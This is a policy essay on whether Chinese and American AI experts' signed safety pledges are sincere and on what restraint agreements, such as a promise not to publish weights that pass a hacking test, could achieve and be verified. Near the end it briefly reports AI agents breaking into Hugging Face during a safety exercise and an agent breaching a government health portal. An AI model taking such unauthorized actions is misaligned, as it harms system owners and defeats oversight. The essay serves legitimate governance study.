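Some signers of "Pacing the Frontier" published comments beside their names, which an official in Beijing can read to judge what they really think. An official in Washington trying to judge a Chinese signer's views usually has only a name under a text that several people negotiated. The signer may believe all of it, or she may be engaging in what the economist Timur Kuran named "preference falsification" in 1987, which is publicly stating a view one does not hold because of social or political pressure.

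A researcher who falsifies her views may sign a warning she finds silly, or not sign one about a danger that worries her. The pressure to do so can come from peers as well as officials. *Reputational Self-Censorship* (Chen, 2021) uses posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, to study people who hide their political views for fear of what their fellow citizens will think. An AI researcher in Beijing or California may similarly keep quiet about extinction if colleagues laugh at the subject.

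Kuran noticed that people who hide what they want often also have to hide what they know. This gives foreign scientists a small advantage over diplomats, because they can check technical claims. When the Academy told Soviet delegates to say that civil nuclear installations were not dangerous, a foreign radiation specialist could have asked Aleksandr Kuzin for his data. But a poor answer would only have shown that Kuzin was wrong, and he may have sincerely believed what he said.

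### Asking people without identifying them

Political scientists measure preference falsification with list experiments, which let people reveal a view without telling anyone they hold it. American researchers have used them to study racism. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* gives an example in which people count how many things on a list upset them, one of which is a black family moving in next door.

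In *Making the List* (2022), Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 internet users in China between April and June 2018. They asked one group how many of four items they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Another group saw the same list with the central government added. Respondents gave only the number, not which items they had counted. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, both groups should have trusted the four original items about equally, so the difference between their averages estimates the share who trusted the government. Averages of 2.1 and 2.9, for example, would put that share at about 80 percent. The actual estimate was 76.7 percent, while 90.4 percent said they trusted the government when asked directly.

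Other online surveys found larger gaps. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) found in four list experiments in mainland China that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 16 to 22 percentage points. Carter, Carter and Schick surveyed about 2,000 people in June 2020 and about 2,000 more that November. In June, 94 percent said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but the list experiments put his support at 65 to 70 percent. The list responses also indicated that fear of repression kept nearly 40 percent from protesting. Carter and colleagues compare their gap with an average of 14 points in authoritarian countries, which *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) calculated from earlier list experiments.

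Hickel's *Support for government in China* points out that list questions are more complicated than direct ones and may cause more errors than they remove. It also cites a 2017 experiment in which respondents who learned that the Communist Party was sponsoring the survey reported no more trust in the political system than the others did. That could mean people were honest, or that they all assumed the party could see their answers anyway. Hickel is right that most of these studies still find majority support for the government. An earlier face-to-face survey by the political scientist Wenfang Tang, which Nicholson and Huang discuss, found a gap of only 4 points.

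How much people overstate their support also depends on the subject. Nicholson and Huang found that people overstated their trust in local government by 5.3 points and in the central government by 13.7. The government had removed the presidential term limit only weeks earlier, and people overstated their support for that decision by 22.6 points. A foreigner should probably be most suspicious of agreement with a recent decision by the top leader.

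### Why surveys reveal little about scientists

These surveys measured the general public's attitudes to the government. A computer scientist's loyalty to the party doesn't show whether she fears AI. Survey respondents also answer anonymously, whereas a scientist signs a pledge by name and her university may read it. Even with anonymity, China Leadership Monitor notes a concern that some respondents treat a survey as a test with right and wrong answers.

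It is unclear even whether scientists hide their views more or less than other people do. Robinson and Tannenberg found the largest gaps between direct and indirect answers among wealthy, urban, female and younger people, and Nicholson and Huang also found that people with high incomes overstated their trust more. These results suggest that a well-paid professor in Beijing hides more because she has more to lose. But Carter and colleagues found more support for the regime among party members and college graduates even when they asked indirectly, so she may hide less because she is more likely to support the regime.

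A list experiment also estimates a group average and, by design, cannot identify who was lying. Researchers would struggle to run one on the signers of a pledge because there are too few of them. Suppose 30 Chinese signers took part, 15 in each group, and the standard deviation of their answers was one item. The estimate's margin of error would be about 70 percentage points in either direction.

### What a signature is worth

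An outsider can still reason about a single signature. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the outsider thinks it equally likely that a scientist believes a text or does not, which gives a starting probability of 0.50. The text matches state policy, so signing is easy. Scientists who believe it sign with probability 0.9, and scientists who do not believe it sign with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone who signed is a believer:

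(0.50 × 0.9) / (0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.7) = 0.56

If 90 of 100 believers and 70 of 100 non-believers sign, 90 of the 160 signatures are sincere. A signature therefore raises the outsider's estimated probability that a scientist is a believer only from 0.50 to 0.56.

Now suppose that the text goes against state policy. Only 30 of the 100 believers dare to sign it, along with 2 of the 100 non-believers. Of the 32 signatures, 30 are sincere, so a signature raises the probability of belief to 0.94. A missing signature lowers it only to 0.42, because 70 believers and 98 non-believers did not sign. If a Chinese professor does not sign a statement that opposes state policy, that is therefore weak evidence that she disagrees with it.

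Five signatures on approved texts may be little better evidence of a scientist's conviction than one. If each signature were independent evidence, the probability that she believes what she signed would rise to 0.78. But a non-believer who signed the first text because her dean likes good publicity will probably sign the other four for the same reason.

The figure of 0.94 also holds only if the outsider knows what the government wants. If officials quietly welcomed the text, perhaps because it would slow foreign laboratories more than their own, 15 of the 100 non-believers might sign instead of 2, and the probability would fall to 0.67. The superintelligence ban that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin asked for may be such a case, because it probably threatened American laboratories most.

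### What would a non-believer have done?

The example depends on how often someone who does not believe the text would sign it anyway. An outsider can ask the same question about anything else a scientist says or does.

Personal sacrifice is useful evidence of conviction because people rarely suffer for an opinion they do not hold. Andrei Sakharov spent almost seven years in exile in Gorky after criticising his government. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin took a smaller risk when they signed the IDAIS statement in London. The signers proposed release delays that could cost Chinese companies money but not the two professors, and the professors' university publicised the statement.

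An outsider who judges scientists only by what they suffer for their commitments would misjudge those who avoid trouble to stay useful. Evgeny Velikhov kept his position and his access to the leadership while Sakharov was in exile, and he did more than most to restrain Soviet weapons. The penalty may also become visible only years later. Officials can punish a signer by turning down her next grant, and even she may not know why.

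If a scientist spoke before the government did, that is some evidence of conviction. There is little such evidence for the 198 Soviet scientists who signed a statement on the party's orders in 1957. There is more for Zeng Yi, who signed the one-sentence warning about extinction from AI in May 2023, nearly two years before the official summary of a Chinese Politburo session on AI mentioned "unprecedented risks".

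However, historians found those orders only in the archives, and outsiders today do not know what Chinese officials were discussing privately in the spring of 2023. Zeng sits on a national AI committee, where he may hear about policy plans before they are published. A government can also let a scientist try out an idea that it may later adopt or disown.

When a scientist's private remarks differ from his public ones, the private remarks can show what he believes. Zhou Peiyuan was more helpful in the canteen at CERN than in his letters, and he had little to gain from this, so what he said in the canteen is probably closer to what he thought about Pugwash.

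Aleksandr Topchiev's sincerity is harder to judge. He passed on Leo Szilárd's paper but disparaged it to the Central Committee. He needed the trust of both Szilárd and the Committee, so either his helpfulness or his disapproval could have been an act. A scientist may also make a private remark on instruction, as Mikhail Millionshchikov may have done when he made a concession on missile defence at Dubna. An outsider learns little when a scientist says the same thing in private as in public, because a well-briefed delegate would do that too. If a foreigner publishes a scientist's frank remark to prove that she is sincere, the scientist may get into serious trouble.

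It should be easiest to tell conviction from instruction when official policy changes. Topchiev's delegation could have objected when Khrushchev resumed nuclear tests in 1958, but the surviving accounts record no public protest from its members. The next year the delegates again demanded an end to testing, but that was still the official position, so the demand doesn't show whether they believed in it.

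Zhou also followed every change in his government's policy on Pugwash, but the conversation at CERN suggests that he had wanted to go back. Obeying a new policy is therefore poor evidence that a scientist never believed in the old one. The Chinese AI signers have not faced such a change, because official language has moved towards their warnings since 2023. Outsiders would learn much more about them if Beijing decided that talk of losing control of AI harmed the industry.

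Scientists' conduct in their own work is harder to fake than a signature. Velikhov was a laser expert when he led the critical review of Soviet laser defences, and if he had cared only about his field's budget, he would have had good reason to recommend more lasers. The review also took place two years before Mikhail Gorbachev, who shared his doubts, came to power.

The comparable Chinese evidence is thin. Zhang Peng's company, Zhipu AI, joined the voluntary commitments made in Seoul soon after he signed the Beijing red lines, which is more than most signers have done. Holding back a profitable model because of a dangerous test result would be more convincing, but outsiders might never hear of it, because companies delay models for many reasons and seldom explain them. Most professors never decide whether to release a powerful model, so outsiders have little conduct to judge them by.

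On this evidence, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng are more likely than not to believe what they signed. They spoke early, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have asked for things their government has not proposed, though none of the three is known to have suffered for speaking out.

### Does it matter whether they mean it?

A rival government might care less about a professor's sincerity than about whether a Chinese laboratory will build a dangerous system, which a sincere professor may be unable to prevent. In the invented example, an outsider could become 94 percent sure that a signer was sincere. If only half of sincere signers could keep their promise against an order from above, the chance that she both meant it and could keep it would be 47 percent. Learning more about her character could never raise that figure above 50 percent, and an insincere signer whose laboratory admitted foreign inspectors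 would be a safer partner.

This objection is right about promises, but a signer can also influence her government's decisions. Sincere believers may argue for restraint at home, in meetings that foreigners cannot attend. Soviet scientists did this when they advised against copying Reagan's missile defences. Someone who had only said what she was told to say at a conference would have had no reason to keep arguing for restraint in Moscow.

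An adviser without convictions can argue well for restraint if it helps her career. She will probably stop when the leaders lose interest, which is when someone most needs to make the argument. A believer may keep trying, but she still needs a leader who will listen, and Soviet scientists waited a long time for Gorbachev. A foreign laboratory would be reckless to slow down because it believed one Chinese professor was sincere. But if it has to choose which Chinese professors to keep talking to over the next ten years, it is worth working hard to find out which ones are sincere.

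## What restraint agreements on AI can experts make under these conditions?

Experts who keep talking to each other for ten years will want a concrete result, which is usually a text they all sign. The promises they can honestly make in it depend on who would have to keep them. A professor can sign a warning without having to do anything afterwards, but if she promises that nobody will publish a certain model, the company that owns the model would have to keep that promise.

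The table sorts possible agreements by who has to keep them, and gives the conditions that matter most for each.

| Agreement | Who has to keep it | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| A shared warning | Nobody | Belief and permission |
| An agreed danger threshold or test | Whoever runs the test | Authorship and permission |
| A personal promise not to do or publish certain work | The signer | Belief, permission and control |
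| A company commitment | The company's leaders | Permission and control |
| A treaty that experts help to draft | Governments | Authorship by the experts, control by the governments |

A shared warning, such as the IDAIS red lines, is useful mainly as evidence of what experts think. It is good evidence only if the signers believe it and were free to refuse to sign.

Experts can write a shared test for a dangerous AI capability, and it hardly matters whether each of them believes in the danger. Suppose a computer scientist in Beijing thinks people exaggerate the danger of AI hacking, but her institute tells her to help write a test for it. If she writes 25 good hacking tasks, an American laboratory can check how good the tasks are by running them on its own models. But she needs to be free to choose the tasks herself. An official who dictated them might pick ones that Chinese models fail,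 so that every Chinese model would look harmless. Her American colleagues can limit the damage by writing another 25. She also needs permission to send her tasks abroad, and may not get it, because a good hacking task is close to a set of instructions for hacking.

A personal promise is usually the least effective kind of restraint agreement in AI, because large models are built by big teams, even though it is the most demanding kind for the signer. It can achieve more if it covers something only the signer knows, such as a training method she has not yet written up, though in China intelligence officers could still demand that she disclose it.

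Company leaders choose which models to train, how to test them and whether to release them, so they have most of the control that researchers lack. Their commitment can be useful even if they don't believe in it strongly, provided that breaking it would lose them customers or official favour. But they need their government to permit the commitment, or at least to be indifferent to it.

Experts who help to draft a treaty can supply definitions, thresholds and methods of checking. The wording can decide what a treaty covers. China's 2018 definition of autonomous weapons, for example, left out any drone that someone can switch off. But only governments can adopt a treaty, and Washington has shown little interest in one, so experts who draft a treaty now may be writing it for a later president. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed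 any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in Portuguese). The same week, however, he told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted safety rules and would work on reasonable ones (The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*).

### A promise not to publish dangerous weights

The hypothetical researcher in Shanghai, who found a way to make a model much better at breaking into computer networks, might sign a promise about open weights. Suppose she and an engineer in San Francisco work for companies that publish their models' weights, or parameters. They and colleagues on both sides promise not to publish any model that can complete more than 10 of an agreed set of 50 network break-ins without human help.

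Experts first have to agree on how to run the test. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with crimes, and a model that refuses every task in a 50-task test scores zero. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, so the testers should use a version that does not refuse. The experts also have to agree on how much time and which tools the model gets. If it completes 8 tasks when given an hour for each and 14 when given a day for each, a company that wants to publish the weights will prefer the one-hour test.

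Before publication, usually only the developer has the weights, so its own staff would run the test. The researcher in Shanghai might see the score, but she would not decide what to do about it. The founder or chief executive would normally make that decision, and would also have to think about customers. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, and open models have helped them win users around the world. A Chinese company that withheld its best model would lose part of that advantage.

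The government could overrule the founder. In July 2026 Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that Chinese authorities had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The commerce ministry led the meetings, and the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu AI's current name abroad) attended. Two of the sources said the limits might cover open models as well as closed ones, and one said officials had discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

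A roundtable of Chinese legal experts in May might suggest what such limits would look like. According to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, the participants proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file a notice with the authorities. More advanced models would need a security review, and the state would bar the most sensitive ones from public release or restrict them to domestic use.

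If Beijing adopted something like the strictest tier, the promise about open weights would be legally binding in China, and the sincerity of the researcher and her chief executive would hardly matter. A ministry rule would bind Z.ai and its competitors. Without one, Zhang Peng of Z.ai, who signed the Beijing red lines in 2024, might hold back a dangerous model on his own judgment, but he could not be sure that his competitors would do the same.

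However, the officials' aims differ from the signers', since the reported talks were about keeping Chinese technology out of foreign hands. A model restricted to domestic use could still help the Chinese army or a criminal in Guangzhou, and neither use would break a promise that covers only publication. Any version that thousands of Chinese companies could download would soon reach other countries, because one person with a copy can send it abroad.

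In San Francisco, the engineer's chief executive would make the decision, perhaps with the board. The American government can also intervene. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted its controls on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards. The News International reports that American officials also asked OpenAI to limit a preview of its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners.

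Anthropic could obey the June order because it ran the models on computers it controlled. If it had published the weights, people abroad would already have had copies, and the order would have achieved nothing. A promise about publication therefore has to work the first time, because neither the engineer in San Francisco nor the researcher in Shanghai can get the weights back. If the engineer's chief executive publishes anyway, she can resign and accuse the company in public, though her contract may stop her from giving the test score. The researcher might not be able to make even the accusation, because an official could call the score a work secret.

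The promise also works only if nearly every capable developer keeps it. Suppose five companies can train such a model, and each has a 90 percent chance of holding it back. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five hold it back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The researcher and the engineer can help write the test and argue for caution, but the promise should come from the companies or their governments.

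### What Chinese companies promised in December 2024

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments related to research restraint. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared these with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that other developers had made in Seoul in May 2024. In both, companies promised to attack their own models to find severe dangers, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal safety bodies. Some of the wording was identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

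The Seoul commitments concentrate on danger thresholds, while the Chinese commitments put more weight on the security of data and infrastructure. In the Chinese commitments, companies promise to adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source models, but they have wide discretion over what counts as appropriate. A Chinese company could discover that its model is good at breaking into networks, add safeguards it considers appropriate, and publish the weights without breaking the commitments.

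Singer suggests that thresholds may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to help the economy and had recently frightened its technology companies with a regulatory crackdown. Lack of corporate interest is a weaker explanation, because three Chinese developers joined the Seoul commitments.

The organisers' official connections may make the Chinese promise more reliable. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry ran the effort with CAICT, the ministry's research body. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups made recommendations that later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an alliance pledge therefore has reason to treat it as an early draft of the law, and to fear the ministry if it doesn't comply. An American company has no such worry about a promise it made purely to please the public,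 and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons after less than seven years.

State backing supports restraint only as long as the state wants restraint, though. The ministry could decide that a powerful open model would help exports, and the companies would then be unlikely to insist on a stricter reading of "appropriate". The rules on algorithms and deepfakes are also an imperfect precedent, because Chinese officials already had strong reasons to control what people saw online.

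American companies' promises have recently gained official backing too. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and in December the White House announced deadlines for carrying it out. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a report in Romanian, lists the deadlines. By the end of 2026 each company had to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and explain how it would set up controls to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By the end of January 2027 each company had to have minimum standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board had to meet and review whether the company was complying with the accord.

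An outside auditor could be very useful for the promise about open weights, by running the 50 tasks and reporting the score in place of the developer's own staff. The deadlines do not require this, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to find that the company's best model is too dangerous to publish. But a company that already lets an auditor in would have less to change than one that does not.

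### What if only one side keeps its word?

The most obvious objection to all these agreements is that they may restrain only the freer side. If a company in San Francisco broke its promise, employees might talk to journalists, customers might sue, and members of Congress might ask questions. A company in Shanghai could break the same promise with far less risk of exposure.

The objection is very strong for some promises, such as a promise to stop a line of secret research. An American laboratory that made one would have no idea whether a Chinese laboratory had stopped too. The objection is much weaker for a promise not to release open weights, because a company cannot publish a model in secret. If one broke the promise, the other signers would know within a day and could stop considering themselves bound.

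Holding back alone can also do some good. The News International reports that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If that holds for hacking, and no Chinese company makes the same promise, an American developer that keeps a dangerous model unpublished delays the danger by roughly seven months. Software companies could use that time to find and fix the weaknesses the model exploits. However, seven months is a rough figure for general ability, and the gap in hacking could be much smaller.

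A second worry is that the other side will use the talks to gather intelligence. Pugwash delegates from both sides reported to their governments, and Chinese law obliges citizens to help intelligence officers who ask. An American engineer should therefore assume that anything she tells a Chinese colleague may reach the Chinese government.

Even proposing a danger test can reveal what a country's models can do. If the Americans propose a hacking task that no Chinese model can do, their Chinese colleagues may conclude that an American model can. The experts can reduce this risk by building the test from weaknesses that are already public and by not sharing their own models' scores with the other side. However, a test made only of known weaknesses may miss what a new model can do. Engineers can still work with colleagues who they know have to report back, as Western scientists did at Pugwash,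 provided they share nothing that they would mind an intelligence service having.

Experts' signatures may also lend credibility to a government that does not comply. Soviet biologists who praised the Biological Weapons Convention abroad made their country look more trustworthy than it was, whether or not they knew about its secret weapons programme. A Chinese or American professor who signs a statement against AI-enabled attacks could do the same for a government whose hackers use AI.

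Foreign colleagues can limit this by praising only actions, such as running a test or holding back a model, and saying nothing about a government's sincerity. The biological weapons treaty had no inspection system, so other countries had little to rely on besides the Soviet signature. When outsiders can check what a laboratory does, they have less need to rely on the signer's reputation.

### What outsiders could check

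A promise about open weights is unusually easy to check because the weights are published. Anyone who doubts that a Chinese model scored below 10 can download it and run the 50 tasks. American and Chinese laboratories could check every open model from the other country this way, without travelling there or asking permission.

The check comes too late to prevent the harm, but it can deter a company that cares about its reputation. The two sides may also disagree about why their scores differ. If the Americans get a score of 12 and the developer got 9, the Americans may have used better tools, or the developer may have stopped trying once it had a score it liked. Two laboratories in different countries should therefore practise on the same older model until they get similar results.

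A promise not to train a certain kind of AI model is far harder to check than a promise not to test nuclear weapons. In 1986 American seismologists in Kazakhstan could monitor for nuclear tests from a distance because an explosion shakes the ground a long way off. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one training a translation program, so inspectors would need records from inside it.

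Suppose a company declares 20 training runs in a year, one of which broke the agreed limit. Inspectors who examine 5 runs at random have a 25 percent chance of choosing that one, and need to examine 15 for a 75 percent chance. If the run that broke the limit took place at an undeclared site instead, inspectors could examine all 20 declared runs without finding it. The largest data centres are difficult to hide because they use so much electricity. But a company can often make an existing model more dangerous with a small fraction of the computing power used to train it, and can do this at a small site that is much easier to hide.

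Both governments would also hesitate to let a rival's inspectors read training records. The Shanghai company could violate Chinese secrecy law by sharing them, and the San Francisco company would worry about trade secrets and export rules. Inspectors could instead bring a sealed test for the company to run on its own computers, and leave with only the score. This would hide the model's weights from the inspectors and the tasks from the company. But the company could substitute a weaker model, so the inspectors would need a way to confirm which model they were testing. The IDAIS Venice statement called for more research on this kind of problem.

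Some promises are almost impossible for outsiders to verify. After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and an army can change which kind it is with a software update.

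It is unclear what would count as a breach. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. If approving the whole operation is enough, one approval could cover a thousand attacks that software chose later that day. Military engineers from both countries could usefully meet to discuss that question without needing to trust each other.

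### From expert talks to official ones

The first agreement on military AI between President Joe Biden and Xi was narrower. In November 2024 they agreed that humans must make decisions on using nuclear weapons. Two months later, Singer wrote that this was the only real result of American and Chinese talks on advanced AI. The agreement also showed how quickly the Chinese government could move, since it had declined to sign a declaration with a similar provision at the Seoul summit in September.

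It is hard to tell how much the experts contributed. The IDAIS scientists had presented their red lines to Chinese officials eight months earlier. But neither president needed scientific advice to conclude that a machine should not start a nuclear war, and neither gave up any weapons. Expert talks may have made the subject familiar, but the presidents could easily have reached the same decision without them.

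The next official talks began in September 2026. China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the two sides, also handle tariffs, so both governments could trade concessions on AI for concessions on other issues, which scientists at an unofficial meeting cannot do.

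Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement in Washington later that week, agreeing to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue one on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and the Greek news site InfoCom noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other.

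Some of the likely topics match what the scientists had asked for. Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In London that April, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed a statement on attacks by non-state actors. The scientists probably helped supply the terms for discussing these risks, but by September officials had more dramatic reasons for urgency. In July, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

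Private visitors can also carry messages in the other direction. In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, met John Thornton of the Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman. He told them the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Neither visitor represented the American government, but Wang could expect people in Washington to hear what he had said.

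In Shenzhen the following month, the two governments gave different accounts of what their leaders had agreed. Bessent described a rule about military decisions in an American television interview. The Chinese foreign ministry said in its summary that both countries should prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, but, as Centrum.cz points out, it mentioned no limits on weapons. Until Beijing confirms the rule, a Chinese military engineer who cited it to his superiors would be relying on Bessent's interview.

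Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear what that round settled, if anything. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the countries to share methods of testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. The promise about open weights would fit that agenda well, since the hardest part of the promise is agreeing on a test and on who runs it.

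The incident channel needs similar work. Paul Triolo, an American consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected both governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could manage.

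A working channel would still help the researcher in Shanghai, who promised to warn her foreign colleagues if she found a dangerous method. If her company had to report such discoveries to the government, and the government had agreed to pass the most dangerous ones to Washington, she could prompt a warning without breaking the law. But officials would decide whether to send it, and they might keep a useful method to themselves. They would have more reason to pass on news of a model that had already escaped the company's control.
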